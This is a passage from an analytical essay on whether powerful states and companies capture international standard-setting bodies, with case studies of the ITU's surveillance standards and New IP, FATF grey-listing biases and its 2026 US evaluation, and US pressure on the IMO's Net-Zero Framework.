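More than 190 states belong to the ITU, each with one vote. Roughly 900 companies, universities and other organizations pay to take part as sector members. They have no vote, but they can read the working documents, submit papers and comment on drafts before approval.

*Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* (Klotz, 2023) describes how the ITU develops a standard. A member proposes a topic, which the ITU calls a Question, to one of the 11 study groups that write standards. States and companies then submit papers, called contributions, that propose a draft or a change to one. Once the text is ready, it can go through a faster approval process if it is technical, while a text with policy or regulatory consequences goes through a slower one in which the ITU formally consults governments. The choice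 of process therefore affects how many governments notice a text before it passes.

An assembly of members appoints the study group chairs, who can serve two four-year terms. The post formally brings no influence over standards, but Baron and Kanevskaia point out that chairs rule on motions, can suspend a meeting and decide whether to allow a vote when the group can't agree. They also think equal voting makes bodies like the ITU especially prone to lobbying, because a strong member can gather the votes of weaker ones.

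ITU recommendations are voluntary until a government writes them into law. African states in particular tend to follow them because they lack the resources to develop their own, according to Wouters in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*. Governments in the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy too. By 2019 Chinese companies were supplying AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, so an ITU standard that matched their products could help them sell more.

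### Who writes the contributions

Klotz collected 49,076 contributions submitted between 2000 and September 2022. Chinese organizations submitted 35 percent of them, South Korean ones 12 percent and American ones 9 percent, although the United States had the most contributors (132, compared with China's 78). The Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom together wrote almost a quarter of the total. China's share of each year's contributions rose from about 4 percent in 2002 to 31 percent in 2010 and 55 percent in 2021.

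Most of this work has little to do with politics. A third of the Chinese contributions, and half of the American ones, went to the study group for optical networks and home connections. Klotz's data don't show which contributions ended up in a standard, though some clearly did. In China Daily, the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan counted more than 500 new international standards projects that China had led between 2017 and 2020, and more than 400 that it had completed. A completed project may still be unimportant, or it may benefit everyone.

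The Chinese government pays for some of this volume. Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study ordered by the US Congress, found substantial subsidies for organizations that help write standards, with the largest awards going to work on international standards. Official Chinese documents measure success largely by counts such as posts held and standards led. The study concluded that the value of China's participation was still disputed and its effect on standards unclear, even though Exovera belongs to an American defense contractor and might be expected to stress the threat. Paying for proposals also makes their number a worse measure of influence, since a company can earn the money with a proposal that changes nothing.

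### Surveillance standards

In September 2017 the state-owned operator China Telecom submitted a *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017). The ITU assigned it to Study Group 16, which works on multimedia. Few outsiders noticed until December 2019, when the Financial Times reported from leaked documents that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. One standard, for street lights, closely mirrored a ZTE product, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. That similarity is much better evidence of a link between a company and a text than a count of papers, though many companies base proposals on equipment they already make.

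By the time of the leak, Study Group 16 had finished several surveillance standards. ITU (2019), the summary of the group's March meeting, gives the attendance as 160 people but does not list their employers. The meeting cleared three texts for final approval by the faster route, covering big data in surveillance, cloud platforms for surveillance, and the architecture of "intelligent" surveillance systems. It also started a new subgroup on visual surveillance under Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, whom the ITU also lists as an editor of the face recognition draft. The written case for the subgroup was openly commercial, calling the potential market "huge" and citing a forecast that the market would reach $68 billion by 2022.

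The face recognition draft covered uses such as identifying suspects, checking identity cards, recording employees' attendance and tracking people's movements, but it contained no safeguards for privacy or personal data. Human rights lawyers objected that the proposals went beyond technical specifications and recommended policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. In spring 2020 the European Commission argued that no one could lawfully apply the standard in the European Union and that the draft should go through the slower approval process. The United States, Canada and Australia shared its concerns.

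The ITU's entry for *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017) records that the draft moved to the slower route in March 2020. That December, China Telecom again asked the study group to accept it, at a meeting chaired by one of the company's employees. Twenty EU countries, the Commission, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan refused. Wouters writes that the chair seemed to have difficulty accepting the lack of consensus, but the chair could not overcome it. In April 2021 the group agreed to stop work.

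At the same April meeting, the group cleared new standards on software-defined cameras, edge computing in video surveillance and tests for surveillance networks (ITU, 2021). It also accepted new projects, including one on "intelligent" surveillance cameras that China Mobile had proposed two weeks earlier in *Propose to initiate a new work item F.IVS-ISC* (2021). *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* is still under study for 2025 to 2028, as a low-priority standard on the faster approval route.

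Chinese companies therefore turned many of their surveillance proposals into standards, but not the one that alarmed other governments. The adopted standards probably help those companies' sales. They may also serve the ITU's purpose, because a city that buys cameras from several suppliers needs them to work together. Nobody seems to have shown that the standards exclude competitors or are technically worse than the alternatives, so they are evidence of influence but not yet of capture. The group worked on face recognition for two years before a leak drew wide attention to the work. An institution that decided every week whether AI hardware could keep running would have to detect a biased proposal much faster.

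### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules networks use to address and forward packets of data. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU's advisory group on standardization to begin long-term research on a replacement, which they called "New IP". Huawei argued that the existing protocol was unsuited to future applications.

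Critics feared that a redesigned protocol would give governments more control over what people do online, and they objected to developing it at the ITU. Engineers develop internet protocols mainly in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join and which has no government members. In February 2020 the Dutch and British internet registries, which manage the .nl and .uk addresses, defended that arrangement at the ITU. Britain and the EU countries later said they saw no evidence that existing bodies had failed to meet new needs. They warned that duplicate work would raise costs and that a centrally planned design could split the global internet into networks under local control.

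Study Group 13 considered the proposal, by then renamed, at a special meeting on December 11, 2020. About 100 Chinese participants attended, and Burundi spoke in favor on behalf of ten African countries. All the EU countries, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it. At its next full meeting, the group found no consensus and ended the discussion.

The hundred participants were an impressive number, but they did not decide the outcome. If each government at that meeting had cast one vote, the opponents Wouters names would have won by about 31 to 11. A vote of the whole membership might have gone differently, since most states took no recorded position and many of them buy Chinese equipment. Because the decision required consensus, the opponents did not have to risk such a vote. As at the Basel Committee, the consensus requirement favored the existing arrangement, which the opponents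 in this case preferred.

ITIF's *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) argues that authoritarian states can push standards that threaten human rights through the ITU because its members are governments. Government membership explains why China chose this forum, but other governments used their membership to stop both New IP and the face recognition standard. The argument fits the less conspicuous surveillance standards better, because few governments seem to have paid attention to them.

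### The contest for the top post

Houlin Zhao of China was Secretary-General of the ITU for two terms, from 2015 through 2022. He openly supported the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad. He also defended Huawei and accused the United States of a "loser's attitude" for opposing its 5G equipment, according to 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker*. Because he was a UN official, his siding with one company in a dispute between members gave other members good reason to worry.

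In the next election, held in Bucharest in September 2022, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States ran against Rashid Ismailov of Russia. Newspapers presented the vote as a choice between an open internet and one under government control, and President Biden publicly endorsed Bogdan-Martin. She won by 139 votes to 25, with 172 member states present. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, so the margin may be weak evidence of what members thought about internet standards.

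ITU members re-elected Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin in Doha in November 2026 (Gulf Times, *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term*, 2026). She ran unopposed and received 164 of the 173 votes cast (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*). *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) reports the other results. Bahrain's Adel Darwish became deputy, Japan's Seizo Onoe will lead standardization, and France's Eric Fournier will lead radio. Estonia's Nele Leosk unexpectedly defeated the incumbent head of development, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, which left no African among the five top officials. The United States and China both won seats on the Council, which controls the budget, and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies, while Russia won a seat on neither.

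Alexander, a former American official, thinks the fight over who governs the internet is fading. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* expresses more doubt, because the conference's closing announcement left the ITU's role unresolved, though governments did agree there to advance AI standards.

An elected head probably has limited control over technical texts. Klotz argues that a Secretary-General can steer the organization's general direction, but that the daily work of the study groups determines what a standard contains. The growth in Chinese contributions supports this view. China's share had already reached 31 percent by 2010, under Zhao's predecessor. It was 33 percent when Zhao took over and 55 percent by 2021, so he may have encouraged the later increase. But New IP failed midway through his second term despite a Chinese ministry's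 support, and work on vehicle recognition continued under Bogdan-Martin. Klotz's data end just as members first elected her, so they can't be used to test whether the change of leader affected who writes the standards.

### An open process or a directed campaign

One view is that China does what Western countries did for decades. Wouters, who is critical of China's tactics, concedes that companies have always played a huge role in technical standards and that Western governments have worked closely with theirs. He cites the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who found that a country does best in international standards bodies when its government and companies "speak with a single voice". The United States also had a privileged position until 2016 through its contract with ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names and addresses, and other governments complained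 that this amounted to control. Western companies took much of their work to bodies such as 3GPP and the IETF, and Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that these companies' lack of interest in the ITU left openings for newcomers.

The other view is that the Chinese state directs its companies to change the rules. A ministry co-sponsored New IP, and the state owns China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that more than half of the industry commenters it analyzed believed China's political system leads companies to participate more than market incentives alone would. These commenters often compete with Chinese companies, but the subsidies they point to are real.

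Research on China's standards system suggests that the state guides companies without fully controlling them. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* describes the government as a facilitator and coordinator, not the sole decision-maker. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a report from the DiploFoundation and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes companies that try to align their proposals with both their own interests and the state's goals. It also found that "China Standards 2035", which Western commentators often treat as a master plan, was a research project that the government had never issued as official policy.

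There is strong evidence of state encouragement but little evidence that Beijing dictates particular proposals. New IP doesn't show whether Beijing does, because a new internet protocol could have brought Huawei sales as well as giving the government more control.

Some participants in standards bodies want to limit how many proposals one member can submit. A staff member at one such body told DiploFoundation that members would adapt to the new rules. A limit also would not have blocked the two proposals that caused the most alarm, since each began as a single paper.

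## The Financial Action Task Force: unequal listing of strong and weak states

The ITU and Codex write standards and leave governments to apply them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also inspects governments and publishes the names of those that apply its standards poorly. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as honest income. It later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it has suspended. Nine regional bodies apply its standards to almost all other countries and territories.

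FATF can favor a strong state without changing its rules, by grading it leniently or declining to list it. The accusations against FATF are therefore mostly about states, although banks matter a great deal once a country is listed.

### From evaluation to blacklist

FATF's standards consist of 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and letting investigators find out who really owns a company. To assess technical compliance, evaluators grade a country's laws and institutions on each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. Since 2014 they have also assessed effectiveness, or what the laws achieve in practice. They grade 11 outcomes, such as how well the country supervises its banks, as high, substantial, moderate or low.

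The evaluators are experts from other governments and international organizations. They study the country's laws for months and then usually spend 13 to 16 working days there, meeting officials and businesses. They draft a report, and the country comments on it. FATF's plenary, the meeting of all its members, then adopts the final version. If the country belongs only to a regional body, that body adopts the report.

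Under the October 2024 version of its procedures, FATF refers a country to a special review group if the report shows any of the following:

- 15 or more of the 40 recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant
- three or more of six core recommendations rated that low (the six cover matters such as checking customers' identity and reporting suspicious transactions)
- nine or more of the 11 outcomes rated moderate or low, with at least two of them low
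- six or more outcomes rated low

The review group gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with a money supply above $10 billion. A country under review generally has a year to fix its main problems. If it falls short, it agrees to a new action plan, its government promises to carry it out, and FATF puts the country on the grey list, the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The country can leave the list after it completes the plan and a team visits to check.

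A country that refuses to commit, or makes too little progress, risks the blacklist. FATF asks governments to have their banks make extra checks on business with blacklisted countries. In the worst cases, it also asks governments to impose countermeasures. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the blacklist, though FATF asks only for extra checks for Myanmar.

Countries with weaknesses too small for a referral may go into "enhanced follow-up", which involves no public list. Experts check their progress after about three years. A low rating on a single outcome is enough to put a country in enhanced follow-up.

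FATF decides by consensus. When members can't agree, the status quo stands, which for a country already under review includes moving on to the next stage. Once the small group of experts handling the case has agreed on a proposal, the plenary also needs consensus to change it. A government friendly to that country therefore has trouble stopping a review already under way, but it can block a public call for extra checks or countermeasures, because that requires every member's consent.

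### 77th for its laws, 4th for its results

*Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (Littrell, 2021) compared the two kinds of ratings for the 106 jurisdictions that FATF and its regional bodies evaluated between 2014 and April 2021. Littrell worked for the central bank of the Bahamas, a small island state that had itself been grey-listed, so he was hardly neutral. But his data were public and his method was simple. He converted each rating to a number from 1 (best) to 4, squared the numbers so that bad ratings counted for more, averaged them and ranked the jurisdictions. Other scoring methods gave nearly the same order.

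| Jurisdiction | Rank for technical compliance | Rank for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |

Littrell doubted that a country could have some of the world's weaker laws and nearly the best results. He thinks effectiveness ratings leave more room for bias than technical ratings, which follow detailed criteria. Effectiveness ratings depend on the evaluators' judgment and on later adjustments by FATF's staff and plenary. Countries outside FATF typically don't learn of those adjustments until members have decided on them.

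The grey list of early 2021 looked just as lopsided. It had 19 jurisdictions, including Panama, Pakistan, Jamaica and Zimbabwe, and none was a member of FATF. Littrell classified only one, Albania, as having a white majority. FATF had not yet evaluated nine of its own members in that round, among them Germany, France, Japan and South Africa, although it had already evaluated many very small states.

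Littrell ran regressions on the 61 jurisdictions with white or black majorities to see whether size and wealth could explain the effectiveness ratings. After he adjusted for the size of the economy, income per person and technical compliance, small islands ranked 20 to 33 places lower than other jurisdictions. Jurisdictions with black majorities ranked 22 places lower than those with white majorities. He admits that critics could fairly accuse him of "data torture" for using so many variables with so few countries, and he stresses that a racial difference in ratings doesn't prove racism.

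The same regressions weaken his charge that FATF favors the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The four ranked 16 to 18 places better on effectiveness than the other variables predict, but a difference that size could be chance. The difference is much larger on technical compliance, where they ranked nearly 60 places worse than their size and income predict. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from harsh grades for their laws. If FATF wanted to favor the United States, its most powerful member, it presumably would not have ranked US laws 77th out of 106, unless its detailed criteria required it.

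### Wealth as an alternative explanation

Rich countries may simply enforce their laws better. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found in *No Country for Dirty Money?* that wealth and population were the main predictors of a country's ratings. Doubling income per person was associated with a rating about 0.16 to 0.27 points higher on a four-point scale, and doubling population with one 0.05 to 0.15 points higher. Membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made no significant difference after adjustment for other characteristics.

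The researchers attribute the pattern to fixed costs. Any country needs specialist investigators and supervisors, and a small, poor one has to spread the expense over few taxpayers. This could also explain much of the gap between the two ratings for small islands. Vanuatu can copy a good law from another country fairly cheaply, but it still needs its own staff to enforce it.

The correlation between wealth and good grades could reflect either competence or favoritism. Fracassi and colleagues, like Littrell, used FATF's own ratings, and evaluators who were too lenient with rich countries would produce the same correlation. Either explanation could also account for the gap reported by AML Intelligence, which found that 43 percent of FATF countries reached a high or substantial level of effectiveness in the last round, compared with 14 percent of countries that belonged only to regional bodies.

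Littrell offers evidence that doesn't depend on FATF's ratings. Three academics, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, posed as customers and asked banks around the world to open accounts, sometimes with obvious signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. Littrell used the results to rank 87 countries by how often their banks were willing to proceed without proper documents. Countries with white majorities did only slightly better than the rest. Of FATF's 15 original members, five ranked in the best quarter and two in the worst. This suggests that FATF's ratings exaggerate the difference between rich and poor countries, though opening accounts is only one part of what evaluators assess.

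Littrell also notes that the largest fines for money laundering fall on big banks in rich countries. He takes this as a sign that those countries have a lot of dirty money, though it could equally mean that their regulators catch more of it. Fracassi and colleagues found that being evaluated raised the number of money-laundering cases a country detected by 31 percent but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. They warn that the crime data are noisy. Without a reliable measure of laundered money, we can't easily say what fair ratings would look like, so an accusation of capture fails Carpenter and Moss's first test.

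### The 2026 evaluation of the United States

The latest evidence is FATF's (2026) evaluation of the United States, published on December 1 and based on a visit in March. According to *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026), FATF called the American system mature and highly capable apart from gaps in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that the United States was rated high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes. It was rated low on the transparency of company ownership and on the supervision of businesses outside the financial sector, where most of the rules do not cover lawyers, accountants and real estate agents. On technical compliance, it was compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 recommendations.

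These figures put the United States well short of three of the four tests for referral. It had ten weak recommendations against a threshold of 15, and two low outcomes against a threshold of six. The third test combines moderate and low outcomes. The United States already had the two low ratings this test requires, but seven more outcomes would have had to fall to moderate. The fourth test depends on the individual ratings for six core recommendations, which the totals don't show. The recommendations on the ownership of companies and trusts, both rated partially compliant, are not among the six. FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up, which implies that it didn't meet the fourth test either, because the procedures require a referral when a country meets any of the four.

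FATF amended the procedures in June 2026, so the thresholds may have changed slightly. If they did not, the United States stayed off the grey list under published rules that apply to everyone, without needing special treatment from members. To list it, members would have had to rate it much lower on many more outcomes. But the rules are lenient toward a country with its particular weakness, because a government can hide the owners of millions of companies and fail only one of 11 outcomes. Nothing in the procedures shows that the United States sought this design.

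The United States has a poor record on company ownership transparency, and it has recently become worse. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found serious gaps in investigators' access to ownership information. Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, from January 2024. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records that the country's rating on company ownership rose from non-compliant to largely compliant.

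In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from the requirement to report their owners, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Foreign businesses must still report their foreign owners, but not any American owners (Fitzgerald, *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies*, 2026). The law was originally meant to cover about 32 million companies. FATF's evaluators estimated that the narrower rule covers 11,667 a year and concluded that the United States had not shown the narrower rule to be proportionate to the risk.

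FinCEN has also asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the reports, about 15 million of them, that American companies filed before they became exempt. It argues that deleting data it would no longer collect is better for privacy and information security. The change also hurts banks, which had hoped to use the database to check their own customers (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*).

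Under the procedures, any delegation may nominate a country for review if it has "substantially backtracked" since its last evaluation or seriously weakened its laws. From March 2025 onward, other members had a plausible case for nominating the United States. If any did, the nomination had no visible effect. They may have thought it sensible to wait for the evaluation due the next year, or been reluctant to confront the United States.

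Still, FATF criticized its most powerful member in plain terms. It again lowered the US rating on company ownership and told the United States to remove the exemption for American owners, months after the Treasury had made it permanent. The Treasury presented the report as recognition of an effective system, while *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) stressed the system's failings. FATF will face a harder test in about three years, when the United States has to report on its progress. If the country has not addressed the main problems, FATF's procedures call for a high-level mission, then a formal statement that it does not sufficiently comply, and possibly a discussion of its membership.

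### Russia and the consensus rule

FATF suspended Russia's membership on February 24, 2023, one year after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine also wanted FATF to blacklist Russia, and so tell banks everywhere to treat Russian business as high-risk. FATF did not, reportedly because China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa objected.

If the reports are right, a few large states protected another, Russia, from a penalty that most listed countries had no comparable allies to prevent. FATF may still have acted within its purpose, because the blacklist is for countries with weak controls on illicit money, and invading a neighbor, however serious, is a different offense. A government could have opposed the listing out of friendship with Russia or because it thought Russia did not meet the criteria. Showing capture would require evidence that Russia's controls were bad enough to justify a listing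 and that the objectors blocked it anyway.

At the same meeting in February 2023, FATF put South Africa on the grey list, Politicsweb reported. South Africa could reportedly help shield Russia but could not keep itself off the list. The current procedures may explain why. South Africa's case began with a poor evaluation and advanced through fixed stages, so it would have stayed on course for listing even if members disagreed. Blacklisting Russia would have required a new agreement among members, so their disagreement left its status unchanged.

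### Members and rich states on the grey list

FATF has also listed members other than South Africa. Iceland, a rich member, was on the list for a year until October 2020, just before Littrell checked it. FATF added Türkiye in October 2021, two months after Littrell's paper appeared. His finding that no members were listed was correct for early 2021 but would have been wrong a few months earlier or later.

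FATF later listed Bulgaria, an EU member, and Monaco, one of the richest places in the world. Neither is a FATF member. In February 2026 it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea (Ukraine's Ministry of Finance, *Підсумки Пленарного засідання FATF, 11-13 лютого 2026 року*, 2026). In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Namibia and Algeria (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Wealth alone evidently does not keep a country off the list. But none of these countries belongs to the G7, and most have little power to retaliate.

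FATF has also tried to ease the burden on the poorest countries. In October 2024 it changed the criteria for deciding which countries to review first, and it expected the change to halve the number of countries with limited capacity that it would list in the next round (FATF, 2024). It announced that it would not prioritize the least developed countries for review unless members agreed that they posed a significant risk. But under its procedures from the same month, a least developed country with a money supply above $10 billion escapes priority review only if members reach consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. One dissenting member could therefore keep such a country under review, whereas under the announced rule one dissenting member could spare it.

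Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, said the change should come with higher standards for the international financial centers that still handle much of the world's illicit money (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). The new criteria give every FATF member priority for review, whatever its size. But that priority matters only after a member has failed one of the referral tests, so removing poor countries from the list will not by itself put more strong ones on it.

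On October 30, 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo from the grey list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Two European jurisdictions and two much poorer African ones left on the same day, which fits the view that countries can get off the list by doing the required work. But this is only one meeting, and a better test would compare how long rich and poor countries with similar initial problems stay on the list.

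### Whether listing hurts

Unequal listing matters most if the lists do real damage. FATF relies on governments to pass on its warnings and on banks to act on them, because it can't fine anyone or freeze an account itself. Compute authorization would rely on chip makers and cloud operators in much the same way. After the October meeting, FinCEN told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their own policies. A bank might then ask more questions about a payment from a listed country, or decide that serving customers there isn't worth the effort.

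Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) makes the best-known case that banks enforce FATF's lists. It found that listing led international banks to move resources away from the listed countries, which raised the cost of ignoring FATF. Under this theory, FATF needs no formal power because market reactions to its lists punish countries.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, found that this result depended on a small sample. Missing data had reduced Morse's analysis to ten listed countries. When they included all the countries listed in the period, the estimated fall in what countries owed to foreign banks shrank from about 14 percent to between 2 and 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant harm to cross-border investment in stocks and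 bonds.

Banks may have little use for FATF's lists. They have to follow many other official lists, which often conflict, and they can buy detailed reports on individual customers from specialist companies. A bank that already knows a great deal about an importer in Jamaica may learn little from FATF's grey-listing of the country.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study published by the Inter-American Development Bank, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared money flows around the dates when FATF announced its decisions and found that grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that would be about $325 million to $650 million a quarter. The effect on outflows was smaller and less consistent.

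These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different flows and a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest loss. An average can also hide serious harm to a few countries that depend on a handful of foreign banks. A bad evaluation becomes public a year or more before the listing, so if banks react to the evaluation, comparing the months before and after the listing will miss part of the damage.

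Fracassi and colleagues studied the effects of evaluations, whether or not a listing followed. In the four years after an evaluation, a country's foreign trade fell by about 4 percent, but foreign direct investment, such as building factories or buying companies, rose by about 8 percent. Stricter rules apparently make individual payments more expensive but reassure long-term investors. Because a country can both lose and gain from an evaluation, it is hard to say how much an unfair rating costs.

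Fear of being grey-listed may matter more than the measured effects of listing. A finance minister who believes that grey-listing will drive banks away has reason to change the law, even if the banks would have stayed. FATF therefore has more leverage over small countries that can't risk finding out whether banks would leave than over the United States, whose banks and currency the rest of the world needs.

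According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, only 40 to 70 percent of lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, probably because banks that have cut ties with it are slow to restore them. If that is right, inflows to the countries that left the list in October may stay below their pre-listing level for some time.

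## The International Maritime Organization: shipowners in delegations and pressure from a great power

FATF's warnings put the most pressure on small countries that can't risk losing their foreign banks. Small countries with large shipping registries are similarly vulnerable at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), because the United States can cause problems for ships that fly their flags. The IMO is the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping, and each of its 176 members has one vote (Zaritsky and Patrick 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). Critics used to accuse the IMO mainly of serving shipowners. Since 2025 the dispute has been about whether one powerful government can stop a climate rule that much of the shipping industry was ready to accept.

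### Registries and tonnage

A ship is subject to the law of the country where it is registered, and its owner can usually choose that country. Open registries accept foreign owners and compete for their fees with low taxes and light regulation. Transparency International (2018), an anti-corruption organization, found that five of them (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) held 52 percent of the world's fleet. Members' contributions to the IMO depend mainly on tonnage, and the same five paid 43.5 percent of the total. Psaraftis and Kontovas report in *Influence and transparency at the IMO* that Panama paid £20.5 million between 2014 and 2017 and the United States £1.0 million.

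Tonnage also affects which rules take effect. A new convention usually needs ratification by a minimum number of states with a minimum share of the world's fleet. But an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, needs only the support of two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting, and then takes effect unless enough parties object. Written objections from states with more than half of registered tonnage are enough to overturn the vote, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. On the 2018 figures, the five registries could have overturned a vote by themselves.

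Once an IMO rule is in force, port authorities can enforce it even against ships from countries that voted no. The European Union could keep refusing meat produced with ractopamine after losing the Codex vote, but a shipping nation that loses a vote at the IMO can't avoid the rule in the same way.

### Companies in the delegations

At a 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee, 31 of 100 member states brought business representatives, according to InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), as reported in The Ecologist's *UN shipping climate talks ‘captured by industry lobbyists’*. *Corporate Capture of the IMO* also accused the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), the main shipowners' association, of leading the opposition to climate rules. The IMO replied that each government decides whom to send.

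The Marshall Islands went furthest, with eight of its 12 delegates at the committee's July 2017 meeting working for International Registries, the private company that runs its ship registry. Transparency International warned that such employees can determine a government's position. Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a mining company that ships large amounts of ore. Transparency International also counted observers at the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees and found that 312 represented trade associations, 101 represented labor organizations and 64 represented civil society.

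Psaraftis and Kontovas found the same pattern at the April 2018 meeting where the committee adopted its first climate strategy. Four of Greece's ten delegates came from the Union of Greek Shipowners, and four of Denmark's 24 came from the shipping company Maersk. DNV GL, a company that certifies ships, had ten people across the German and Norwegian delegations and that of an industry association. Some delegates' listed affiliations hid their real employers. Environmental groups had access too, and the Clean Shipping Coalition brought 29 people, including staff of InfluenceMap.

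Countries with large fleets did not always have large delegations. Greece controlled the world's biggest fleet but ranked only 17th in papers submitted to the two main committees. Psaraftis and Kontovas could think of one major decision that Greece clearly influenced, which was the IMO's 2004 reversal, after Greece intervened, of a plan to require double hulls on bulk carriers. They also criticized InfluenceMap for treating every technical doubt about a climate measure as obstruction, and found no evidence that the industry had coordinated to slow the work. Their conclusions rest partly on their own experience of the meetings, so they are more an informed judgment than the result of a test.

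A country's position at the IMO cannot always be inferred from who employs its delegates. In 2021 the Marshall Islands joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 on each ton of greenhouse gas from ships, one of the strictest proposals then before the IMO. The Marshall Islands' registry company evidently could not or would not prevent this.

Prehn (2025), a longtime industry delegate, disputes in his dissertation *Breaking Through* that states or companies have captured the IMO. He studied three environmental negotiations and concluded that the chair has the most influence on controversial issues, by choosing which options to present and when to decide. Some results matched no delegation's wishes. His career gives him a reason to play down industry influence, but he also saw informal meetings that attendance lists don't cover.

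Transparency International asked the IMO to set rules for appointing delegates and to let journalists name speakers without their consent. By July 2018 the IMO had not committed to any concrete reform, according to Transparency International's *New report shows poor policies at UN shipping agency*. International Registries still had a connection with the Marshall Islands delegation seven years later. Its *Marshall Islands Report* (2025), filed under American foreign-agent law, lists an item on the country's "Delegation Activities at IMO".

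### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 IMO members set a target of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. Their plan for reaching it, the Net-Zero Framework, would amend MARPOL's rules on air pollution. It covers the large ships that produce 85 percent of the industry's emissions and sets two standards for how clean their fuel must be, which both tighten every year. A ship that misses the higher standard pays a fee on the shortfall into an IMO fund, and one that also misses the lower standard pays more. A ship that beats the higher standard earns credits, which it can sell to ships that miss the lower one. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

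In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that backed the plan, but sixty-three delegations still approved it.

The threats became more specific before the October session that was supposed to adopt the framework. American officials raised the possibility of tariffs on its supporters. On October 10 the secretaries of state, energy and transportation said they were also considering port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials. Reports of bullying grew during the session. Andrew Forrest, founder of the mining company Fortescue, complained of "intimidatory tactics", according to MarineLink's *IMO Adjourns, Industry Responds* (2025).

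On October 17, 57 countries voted to adjourn for a year, 49 voted against and 21 abstained, according to S&P Global, which notes that the motion needed only a simple majority of 54. According to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025), some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April, while Greece, Cyprus and Japan, all with large shipping interests, abstained. Argus says Saudi Arabia proposed the delay, but Offshore Energy says Singapore proposed it and Saudi Arabia called the vote. The Maritime Executive traces the vote to a suggestion from IMO staff.

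The framework's supporters would probably have lost a vote on adoption too. If all 21 abstainers had joined the 49 and the 57 had voted no, support would have been 55 percent, well short of two-thirds. But many of the 57 had not declared a position, and some may have wanted more time without wanting to reject the framework.

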